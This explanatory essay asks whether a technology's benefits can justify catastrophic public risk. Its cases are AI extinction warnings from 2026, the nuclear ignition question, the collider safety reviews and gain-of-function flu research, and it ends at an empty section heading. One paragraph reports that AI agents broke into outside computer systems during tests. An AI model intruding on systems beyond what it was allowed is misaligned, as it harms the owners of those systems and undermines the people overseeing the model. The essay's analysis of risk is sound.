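# Whether the benefits of a technology can justify exposing the public to catastrophe

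## The question and the cases that raise it

Some technologies promise large benefits to society but could also cause disaster for people who never agreed to the risk. The usual examples are nuclear weapons, experiments on dangerous pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Their defenders often argue that the benefits justify the risk, and regulators, company boards, researchers and citizens have to judge whether they do. The question involves moral philosophy, the practice of safety regulation and decision theory, which studies choice under uncertainty.

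A small case has much of the same structure. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) imagines a passenger riding in a taxi with two close relatives as the drawbridge ahead begins to lift. The driver, annoyed at the delay, offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström thinks any sane passenger would decline.

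He then compares the driver with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was about to release the AI model GPT-5. Altman too hoped for a good result, a product useful to many millions of people, and had to weigh it against a much greater possible harm, an AI that takes control of the world from humans and perhaps kills them all. But the cases differ in three ways. The passenger knows the probability of a crash, whereas nobody has a reliable probability for the AI disaster. The AI product might do more good than the taxi ride, but it risks eight billion lives instead of four. And the driver asks his passengers, while Altman has asked almost none of the people whose lives he may be risking.

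Häggström holds that all three differences give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has. This is easy to accept for the missing permission, but the other two differences need more argument. An unknown probability might be lower than 1% as well as higher, so not knowing it counts against the release only if we add a further principle, such as Häggström's demand that developers show the risk to be small before they go ahead. The stakes are higher on both sides, since a cure for a common cancer is worth far more than the driver's five minutes, so it matters whether the benefit has grown as much as the harm.

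### Risk, expected value and catastrophe

The word "risk" has several meanings, and people who argue about technology often shift between them. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Hansson (2004) illustrates them with smoking. Lung cancer is a risk in the sense of an unwanted event, and smoking is a risk in the sense of its cause. The risk that smoking shortens a smoker's life, which may be as high as 50%, is a probability. Professional risk analysts usually mean the probability multiplied by a measure of how bad the event would be. Decision theorists also use the word for any choice in which the probabilities are known. Here, "risk" has its everyday meaning of a chance of harm, like the 1% chance of the crash. The analysts' measure needs a separate name, because a "small risk" in their sense may be a tiny chance of an enormous disaster.

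That name is expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose each of the four people in the taxi has forty years left to live. With a 1% chance of death, each loses an expected 0.4 years, about 146 days, in exchange for just under five minutes. If only lifetime counts, the jump breaks even when the chance of a crash is about one in four million.

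Expected values are a good guide to what will happen when the same kind of event recurs many times. Hansson points out that if a region can expect 300 road deaths a year with compulsory safety belts and 400 without, about 100 more people a year will die if belts are not compulsory. Expected values are a weaker guide to a single rare event. Hansson compares a 0.001 probability of an accident that kills 50 people with a 0.1 probability of one that kills a single person. The expected numbers of deaths are 0.05 and 0.1, but someone who picks the lower number cannot know that fewer people will die as a result. Pooling many such decisions helps up to a point, but no amount of pooling can average out a nuclear war.

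Häggström finds the same difficulty in releasing an AI model that has one chance in a million of killing all eight billion people alive. The expected number of deaths is 8,000, although the actual number would be either zero or eight billion. He thinks the expected number deserves very serious weight, but he declines to condemn the release on that figure alone, because decision theorists still dispute how to treat a very small probability of a very large harm.

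Risk imposition means exposing other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. A taxi driver who jumps the bridge without asking the three passengers, and lands safely, has still imposed a 1% risk of death on them. In Hansson's example, an engineer sends one very heavy load over a bridge she has not reinforced, knowing that it has a 50% chance of collapse, and the bridge holds. Judging her by the outcome alone would mean concluding that she acted rightly, which few people would accept. The outcome is also known too late to guide her choice. Similarly, OpenAI released GPT-5, and no AI took over the world. This is some evidence about how large the risk was, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI was entitled to impose it.

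A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on the scale of a society or the world, such as a pandemic that kills tens of millions of people or the collapse of democratic government in a large country. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A war that killed half of all people would be catastrophic but not existential if the survivors could rebuild. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might be existential even if it killed no one. Existential catastrophes need separate treatment because no later generation could repair the damage.

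### Who bears the risk and who gains

Hansson writes that risks do not just exist, but that people take them, run them or impose them on others. It makes a moral difference whether someone risks their own life or somebody else's to earn a fortune. A mountaineer and a family living below a badly built dam may face the same yearly probability of death, but only the mountaineer chose the danger.

Whether people choose a risk is separate from whether they benefit from it. A volunteer in a vaccine trial chooses a risk whose benefit goes mostly to strangers. A city that chlorinates its tap water exposes residents to a slight chemical risk they did not choose, but also protects them from cholera. Risks that people neither choose nor benefit from are the hardest to justify. Hansson describes a polluting factory in Sweden whose economic benefits to the population as a whole outweigh the total harm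 to health. The neighbours bear all of that harm and receive a much smaller share of the benefits. The factory passes a standard risk-benefit analysis, which compares totals and so allows a large enough gain to one person to offset any loss to another.

Powerful AI fits none of these patterns exactly. An AI company's owners and customers gain, and people who never use the product may gain too if it speeds up medical research. Everyone bears the risk of the worst outcome, including people who would have refused that risk.

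Hansson proposes starting from the presumption that each person has a right not to be put at risk by others, and then asking what can override that right. Something must be able to override it, because anyone who drives through a town slightly raises everyone else's chance of death, and a society that forbade every such act could not function. Here the question is whether the large benefits of a technology are enough to override the right when the possible harm is catastrophic.

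### What AI developers said in autumn 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on the social network X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work, and were "gambling with our lives." CBS News, in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, quoted his posts and a reply from his former colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan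 to solve alignment for superintelligence.

Hubinger's 10% estimate was repeated more widely than its qualifications. Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* reported that he also described the risk from existing models as low; he was worried about future systems able to improve themselves. Financial Express noted in *'AI could kill all humans'* that the estimate was his own and that Anthropic had not adopted it as an official figure. A low risk now is consistent with a 10% risk overall, but the combination makes the judgement harder than in the taxi, where the driver faces only one jump. An AI company faces a long series of releases and training runs, each perhaps of low risk, and Hubinger's 10% applies to where the whole series leads. Someone who assesses only the next model may therefore approve every step towards an outcome that they would have rejected as a whole. By the same arithmetic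 that gave 8,000 expected deaths for a one-in-a-million risk, a 10% risk gives 800 million.

Several other insiders agreed with the warning. Samuel Marks, also of Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned (Constantin 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*). Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, now saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

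Other scientists disagreed, for different reasons. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought that Coxon exaggerated what AI was likely to do soon, though he found the account of reckless thinking inside the two companies plausible. *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, in Talking Points Memo, quotes him and adds the objection that nobody has a framework for assigning probabilities to extinction. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, saw no real evidence that AI models will inevitably pursue goals that end in people's deaths. The BBC interviewed him along with other sceptics, and the Albanian news site Mesazhi relayed its account in *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë*. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, spoke only about the record so far and would not predict the future, Hall notes in *AI insiders fear extinction.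 Security experts see a familiar fight*. AI agents had broken into outside computer systems during tests that summer, and Dinaburg regarded the break-ins as mostly security failures and better security practice as the more attainable remedy.

Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and the computer scientist Wendy Hall told the BBC that some of the alarm might be marketing, as the Bulgarian site Vesti.bg reported in *„Шансът ИИ да убие хората е над 10%“*. Marketing is a poor explanation of Coxon's conduct, because Constantin reports that he left two months before his shares in Anthropic would have vested, so he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues that such warnings hurt the companies by inviting hearings and pauses, although it also calls any percentage for extinction guesswork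 and notes that whistleblowers can build good careers. Sincere warnings show that people close to the technology believe the danger is real, but they are weak evidence of its size because sincere people can be wrong.

The companies are more guarded in their formal documents. In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk that its models could automate research in a way that leads to catastrophic harm as low but, according to Vesti.bg, said it was less confident of this than before. In the prospectus for its share sale, filed on October 26, it warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." According to *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, in Hindustan Times, the danger arises if people misuse or weaponise AI systems, or if the systems replicate or operate with a high degree of autonomy. Anthropic acknowledges in the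 prospectus that the concern exists even within the company, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

Companies that plan to sell shares routinely list every danger they can think of, as a finance professor says in CBS News's *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The warning gives no probability and is little help in estimating one, but it means the company cannot later claim that it had not considered the possibility of catastrophe. The filing's passage on insurance may matter more. Anthropic tells investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Ordinary dangerous businesses can at least promise to compensate the people they injure, but a company could not keep that promise for a harm of this size.

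The hoped-for benefits are on the same scale. According to *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* in Hindustan Times, an earlier draft of the prospectus argued that AI could reshape the world economy more profoundly than industrialisation, electricity or the internet did.

### The older cases and the order of the judgement

Nuclear weapons and gain-of-function research raised this question before AI did. Governments keep nuclear weapons to deter attack, which exposes the whole world to the risk of nuclear war. The first nuclear test, in 1945, went ahead before physicists had entirely ruled out that it would ignite the atmosphere. In gain-of-function research, scientists give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals. This may help the world prepare for a pandemic, but it could also start one if the pathogen escapes.

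In each case, a person told that the benefits justify the risk can test the claim in the following order. The order matters because a comparison of benefits with risks is only as reliable as the estimates it uses, and because a favourable comparison does not show whether those at risk have been treated fairly.

1. Estimate how likely the catastrophe is and how bad it would be, including when there is no track record to consult.
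2. Establish the counterfactual benefit, which is what the project adds beyond what people would gain without it, and look for a safer route to the same end.
3. Compare the risk with the benefit, and find out how far the answer depends on whose welfare counts.
4. Ask whether each person exposed could reasonably object.
5. Check the risk against the demands of precaution and against any limit that no benefit can buy off.
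6. Weigh harms that a count of deaths leaves out, above all the loss of democratic government.
7. Examine the arguments against restraint: that a competitor would go ahead anyway, and that regulation holds back progress.
8. Settle who, if anyone, may accept the risk on behalf of everyone else.

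## Estimating a risk that has no track record

Fire insurers can price a policy because many houses have burned down. Nobody has a comparable record of ignited atmospheres, engineered pandemics or AI takeovers, so researchers have to estimate their probabilities in other ways. They can model the process to work out whether the disaster could happen at all, use accident records from similar activities, or ask experts for their judgement. Each method can mislead, because the model may leave out something important, the new activity may differ from the old ones, and the experts' judgement may not have been tested against past outcomes.

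### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

During the Second World War, physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, considered whether an explosion could heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, and whether the heat from that fusion could spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the answer in report LA-602 in 1946, a year after the first test. The question suits a physical model because the reaction can spread only if fusion supplies heat faster than the hot air loses it.

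*Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, 1946) concluded that it was unreasonable to expect nitrogen fusion to spread, and that a reaction consuming the whole atmosphere was even less likely. But it admitted a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than it had assumed, and it recommended further work because its argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. It gave no probability of disaster. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds the report's case against a runaway reaction convincing.

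The real safety argument included no probability, but one became famous anyway. The physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck that he would not have gone ahead if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent cannot see how any meaningful calculation could have produced this figure. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, a central figure in the original work, about it. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up and that it was far too large.

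Even expert physicists' models can fail when the stakes are high. In March 1954 Los Alamos scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, which they expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. They understood the theory but left out of their model the contribution of lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one fisherman died.

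*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) classes this as an error in the model, as distinct from an error in theory or calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because of an error in theory, since nobody then knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error, when one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

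### The collider reviews

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. Some people feared it might destroy the Earth. The most discussed danger was a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter containing "strange" quarks, which ordinary matter lacks. If strangelets were stable, carried a negative charge and survived the collision, one might attract nuclei and convert them into more strange matter until it consumed the planet. Brookhaven's director asked four physicists to investigate. In their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* they concluded that established physical laws "firmly excluded" the scenarios, and they saw no reason to delay the collider.

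A second argument relied less on theories about strange matter. The Moon has survived billions of years of bombardment by cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. Two groups of physicists used this fact and the observed rate of exploding stars to calculate upper limits on the risk. The main limit based on the stars was two in a hundred million over the ten years that RHIC would run.

Kent points out that such a limit is the highest risk consistent with the observations, not an estimate, and that the true risk may be zero. But anyone who relies on the limit alone has to ask whether the experiment would be acceptable if the risk really were that high. With the six billion people then alive, the limit corresponds to 120 expected deaths. The first version of the Brookhaven panel's review described much weaker limits, one of them about one in 10,000, as leaving "a comfortable margin of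 error." The panel withdrew the phrase after Kent criticised it, and based its case on the theoretical arguments. As Kent understood it, the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the first version, and he knew of no attempt to obtain approval again.

The cosmic-ray argument also had a gap. Observers can live only on planets that have survived, so they would see much the same reassuring evidence even in a universe where collisions often destroy planets. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005 and, after correcting for it, put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion a year. But Ord and colleagues note that RHIC had by then been running for five years on a safety case with a flaw its reviewers had missed.

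The physicists who assessed the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a more powerful machine at CERN near Geneva, made a stronger case, in which each argument matters only if the ones before it fail. The fear this time was that the machine would create microscopic black holes. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano first argued that several different theories imply that any such black hole would evaporate almost at once. If those theories are wrong, cosmic rays should have made stable black holes too, and the Earth could have survived these only if black holes quickly lose their electric charge, which known physics makes unlikely. If they do lose it, the black holes would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

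### The chance that the argument is wrong

In a talk at Oxford, Mangano spoke of a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that the chance of an error in such an estimate is far greater than the chance of disaster it gives. Ord and colleagues express the same objection as a formula.

A safety report gives the probability of disaster on the assumption that its argument is sound. In fact the argument is either sound or flawed, so the total probability has two parts:

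P(disaster) = P(disaster and sound) + P(disaster and flawed)

The probability that two things are both true equals the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Writing "|" for "given that", we get:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but we think there is one chance in a thousand that its argument has a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it does. The chance that the argument is sound and disaster happens anyway is 0.999 × 0.000000001, or just under one in a billion. The chance that the argument is flawed and disaster happens is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and 99.9% of it comes from the case where the argument is flawed. Refining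 the original calculation would hardly help. Even if the report's figure fell to 10⁻⁴⁰, the total would still be about one in a million.

One chance in a thousand of a serious flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one and ten of every thousand papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. They count about thirty steps in one of the RHIC safety papers. Even with one chance in 10,000 of an error at each step, the chance of at least one error is about three in a thousand.

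The correction matters only when the original figure is very small. If the report had given a risk of 10%, the same inputs would change the total by about 0.01 percentage points. An estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion but too low by far more, which answers the objection that a flaw might just as easily mean the risk is lower than reported.

Another objection is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that when there is no plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two possibilities cancel. They also apply the formula to their own reasoning. Even if it has only a 10% chance of being right, the total probability in the example is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

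The formula's weak point is P(disaster | flawed), which nobody can measure. A mistake in a proof of safety is not evidence of danger, and the gap that Tegmark and Bostrom found did not make RHIC any more dangerous. Someone who thinks the chance of disaster would be one in a billion even if the argument failed will get almost exactly the report's figure. The formula therefore cannot show that a collider is dangerous, only that a tiny probability depends on a judgement about what would happen if the experts were wrong, and that a second, independent argument, like those for the LHC, is more useful than an even smaller probability from the first.

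### One accident record, two answers

Pathogen laboratories do have an accident record, and both sides of a dispute over gain-of-function research used it. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, tried to quantify the danger of such work.

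Workers in US high-containment laboratories had four recorded infections over 2,044 laboratory-years, a rate of about 0.2% per laboratory per year. In simple models of influenza, the chance that one infected worker would start a global outbreak is between 5% and 60%. Multiplying the infection rate by this chance gives a pandemic risk of about 0.01% to 0.1% for each laboratory-year.

To estimate the death toll, they assumed the virus would infect 24% to 38% of seven billion people and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. These inputs give roughly 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths, but the article prints 2 million to 1.4 billion. The lower figure looks like a slip, because their minimum of 2,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year fits 17 million, not 2 million. Even short, careful papers can evidently contain the kind of calculation error that Ord and colleagues describe.

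Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, started from the same US accident reports. He concluded that an infection in his laboratory would spread to others far less often than once in 33 billion years. Ten people had access to the laboratory, which lets us convert his figure to a rate per laboratory-year. That rate is about 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. The whole gap comes from seven changes to the inputs. The last column of the table gives the objections in Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*.

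| Fouchier's change | Divides the risk by | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only infections with viruses, of which the reports contain none, and counts per worker | about 14 | A record of zero does not mean a rate of zero, and people with access may spend little time in the laboratory |
| Airtight cabinets, training, work in pairs | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccination of staff | about 3 | The 0.2% rate already includes many vaccinated workers |
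| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 | The rate already includes prompt treatment, and someone has to notice the exposure |
| Infected staff give off less virus | 100 | Between 5 and 8 is more likely |
| Quarantine | 100 | No data support the number |
| Ferret viruses spread less well in people | 2 | The experiments were meant to reveal the danger to people |

The first change shows how little an accident-free record can prove. If the true rate of viral infections were 0.15% per laboratory-year, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 2,044 laboratory-years. So at the usual 95% confidence level, the record cannot rule out a rate almost as high as the one Lipsitch and Inglesby used. Dividing three by the number of accident-free laboratory-years gives roughly the highest rate that the record cannot rule out.

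The biggest reductions come from the round numbers. If we drop the factor of 10 for equipment and training and the factor of 100 for quarantine, and reduce the factor for virus shedding from 100 to 8, the gap shrinks from 40 million to about 3,000. Multiplying the factors is also valid only if the safeguards are independent, and several of them fail together. If nobody notices an exposure, the worker gets neither antiviral drugs nor quarantine. Lipsitch and Inglesby cite three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which staff moved dangerous material out of high containment, believing it was harmless. The safety cabinets in the original laboratory could not have protected the people who received it.

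Lipsitch and Inglesby acknowledge that their figure may be too high. Many laboratories that do this work have better protection than those in the record, and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. US laboratories of all kinds reported 11 laboratory infections between 2004 and 2010, and none passed to a second person, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*.

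In a third estimate, the consultancy Gryphon Scientific put the chance of an accidental pandemic from all such research in the United States at 0.002% to 0.1% a year. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* doubles this to allow for deliberate misuse, then multiplies the result by four to cover the rest of the world, which gives 0.016% to 0.8% a year. Gryphon's range covers a whole country but is no higher than Lipsitch and Inglesby's range for one laboratory, so Lipsitch and Inglesby may well have overestimated the risk. But Gryphon's range is millions of times higher than Fouchier's figure, which should carry little weight in a decision about the field as a whole.

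### Asking experts

There is no tested model of an AI catastrophe, and no record of accidents similar enough to estimate the risk from. Most of the percentages cited for this risk, including Hubinger's 10%, are therefore judgements.

When a risk has no track record, researchers can at least collect people's estimates of it systematically. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 (*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 2025). The median expert said 0.3%. The researchers then asked how the estimate would change if AI models reached particular levels of skill. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5% if a model could match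 a top team of virologists at solving practical laboratory problems.

Most participants expected that to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. Anyone who trusts the experts' conditional answer should therefore replace 0.3% with 1.5%, although their poor timing is also a reason to trust them less. The experts expected safeguards to reduce the risk considerably. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also made their models hard to trick into helping and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

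The organisation Active Site later ran a randomised experiment on whether access to language models improves people's laboratory skills. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters predicted the result better than the biosecurity and virology experts did. After seeing the result, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the probability of a large outbreak in 2028.

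The choice of panel matters because experts and superforecasters often disagree. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares their forecasts of the chance that a genetically engineered pandemic will kill more than 1% of the world's people by 2100. The median biosecurity expert gave 10.25%, higher than roughly nine in ten superforecasters. AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that nobody has yet shown they do as well on "what if" questions like those in the virology study.

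Another survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), covered AI risks of every kind. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 risks, each rating only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030.

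On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if organisations and governments continued their existing practices. The highest estimate was 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%), for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. With practical, cost-effective countermeasures, that estimate fell to 12%, and the estimates for all 24 risks stayed above 5%.

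The survey's percentages should not be used as the probability of human extinction, because its definition of catastrophe was much broader. A loss of more than $100 billion counted even if nobody died, and a single bad hurricane can cost that much. Forecasters in tournaments gave much lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35%, for the deaths of 800 million people by 2030, and much of that difference must come from the definition. The surveyed experts had also chosen AI risk as their field, and only 20% of those the researchers invited directly completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not as measured frequencies, and warn against combining them into a chance that at least one catastrophe will happen.

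*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay, argues that governments should not base policy on percentage estimates of extinction risk. Insurers calculate the risk of a car crash from records of similar drivers, and astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid strike from physics. AI extinction has neither comparable past cases nor a validated theory, so a percentage makes a guess look like a measurement. The essay adds that governments owe citizens a justification for burdensome restrictions, and that a number nobody can explain does not provide one.

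*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, had no large statistical trials to draw on. Risk managers often have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities from experts. They cannot avoid this by doing nothing, since that is also a choice.

The objection holds against any policy that would be right at a risk of 10% and wrong at 3%, because no survey can distinguish between the two. But it doesn't justify releasing a model. A developer who does so also assumes that the risk is low enough to accept, and no record or theory supports that assumption either. A decision-maker can work out how high the risk would have to be to change the decision, and then ask whether anyone can defend a lower estimate.

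### How small risks add up

An estimate for one release or one laboratory leaves out the others. Suppose each release of a new AI model carries a 2% chance of catastrophe. The chance that one release passes safely is 98%, and the chance that *n* releases in a row do so is 0.98 multiplied by itself *n* times. With *p* for the risk of each release, the chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore:

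1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each release carries a 2% risk of catastrophe, the total risk is about 10% after five releases, 18% after ten and 33% after twenty, and it passes 50% at the thirty-fifth. To keep the total over twenty releases down to 2%, each release could carry a risk of only about 0.1%.

*Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* counts 14 laboratories that were working in 2017 on bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, ten years of work in all 14 would carry a 1.4% to 13% risk of causing a pandemic.

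The formula assumes that each release carries the same risk and is independent of the others. If every model relies on one safety method that either works or does not, the releases may all turn out safe or unsafe together, and the total risk stays closer to 2%. If each model is more capable than the last, the risk per release may rise, and the total grows faster. A run of safe releases is weak evidence that the risk is low. At 2% per release, twenty in a row would be safe about two times out of three, and if the catastrophe is extinction, any record that people can examine will contain only safe releases.

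### Signs of an unreliable estimate

Any of the following is a reason to trust an estimate less:

- It is far smaller than the chance of a mistake in the argument for it, and nobody independent has checked the work. Ord and colleagues recommend that one team assess the risk and a second team try to prove the first one wrong.
- The people who made it stand to gain from the answer. All four members of the RHIC panel were physicists, and *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that a delay could have helped CERN, Brookhaven's rival. Fouchier disclosed that he worked on ferret transmission himself and was an inventor on a related patent.
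- It depends on unsettled theory. Before the panel met, one of its members, Frank Wilczek, had argued that colliders of the time could not make black holes, but later work in string theory undermined his assumptions.
- Its adjustments are round numbers that all push the same way.
- It measures something other than the harm in question, such as financial losses when the decision is about deaths, or one laboratory when it is about a whole field.
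- It stays in use after its makers have changed their case. In April 2003 Brookhaven's website was still sending readers to the uncorrected version of the RHIC review, as Kent found.

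## Establishing the benefit and looking for a safer route

Only the benefit that depends on the risky step, called the counterfactual benefit, can offset the risk. People who defend a risky project often list everything good that its whole field might produce. Suppose the taxi driver could take another bridge that adds only one minute to the trip. The jump then saves one minute instead of five, which lowers the break-even chance of a crash from about one in four million to one in 21 million.

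Four questions help to establish how large a claimed benefit really is:

- Would it happen without the risky step? If a safer method would achieve nine-tenths of the gain, only the last tenth counts in favour of the risk.
- Would restraint lose it, or only delay it? People who die during a ten-year delay lose the benefit for good, but later generations still receive it.
- Who receives it? A gain that goes mostly to the developer's customers does little to justify a risk to everyone.
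- How strong is the evidence for it? A gain that researchers have measured in a trial deserves more weight than one that they hope for.

### What dangerous flu experiments add

Most gain-of-function research is not dangerous. Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning dangerous gain of function*, found nearly 20,100 papers with the term in their title or abstract. After screening them, they judged that 145, fewer than 1%, appeared to describe dangerous work. People who defend the ferret experiments by citing the achievements of the whole field are therefore citing mostly the results of other experiments.

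Defenders of the ferret experiments say they show which mutations to look for in wild viruses, and that this early warning lets manufacturers start on a vaccine sooner. The best-documented example comes from Cambodia, where 26 people caught H5N1 bird flu in 2013 and 14 died. Some of the viruses carried mutations that laboratory experiments had linked to airborne spread between ferrets or to stronger binding to the type of receptor found in the human airway. Experts at the World Health Organization (WHO) therefore gave priority to turning one of the Cambodian viruses into a candidate vaccine virus, a weakened strain from which manufacturers can make a vaccine. Schultz-Cherry, Webby and colleagues (2014), in *Influenza Gain-of-Function Experiments*, write that without gain-of-function data there would have been no reason to choose that strain.

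Their own account suggests a smaller benefit. Rising human cases and changes in the viruses since the earlier vaccine candidates also gave the experts reason to propose a vaccine against this group. The experiments raised the priority of one vaccine. *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?* (Adam, Magee and colleagues, 2017) reports that the quick response may have saved at least a month, but that making a matched vaccine takes three to six months, too long to affect the peak of an epidemic. Investigators later found that the patients had not infected one another and that the mutations had arisen inside them, not in poultry. Nobody can prove whether the response prevented a pandemic.

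### The argument from the Nuremberg Code

The Nuremberg Code, which judges set out in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors, requires that an experiment on people promise results "unprocurable by other methods or means of study." *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) argues that the Code's principles apply with even more force to experiments that endanger the public. People who might catch an escaped virus have no chance to refuse, as participants in a trial do.

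US funding rules already had a similar condition, which allowed the government to pay for experiments to make certain bird flu viruses more transmissible only if no safer method could answer the same scientific question. Lipsitch and Galvani propose asking instead whether a safer method could deliver the same benefit to public health. The choice between these tests largely determines whether an experiment passes. The only direct way to learn which mutations let a particular H5N1 virus spread between ferrets is to make a virus that does, but researchers have many other ways to reduce deaths from influenza. The broader test fits the argument better, because defenders justify the risk by the lives the research could save.

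Lipsitch and Galvani list safer approaches, including computer models of viral proteins, tests on single proteins, viruses that cannot reproduce, and comparisons of natural human and bird strains. Researchers could also develop vaccines against many strains at once, or learn to make vaccines faster. Many of these methods are cheaper, so researchers can test more variants. They accept that fully understanding how flu spreads between people will eventually require work with whole viruses, but seasonal strains would be safer for this because people already have some immunity to them.

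They also doubt that a list of dangerous mutations would give useful warning. Between 2008 and 2013, countries reported more than 1,580 outbreaks of dangerous bird flu, involving over five million birds. In roughly the same period, the main US database received only about 1,400 complete or partial H5N1 sequences from birds, most of them more than eight months old when they became public. Even clear warnings did not always lead to action. When natural H7N9 bird flu infected people and was found to spread through the air between ferrets, most of China's live bird markets stayed open.

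### The researchers' replies

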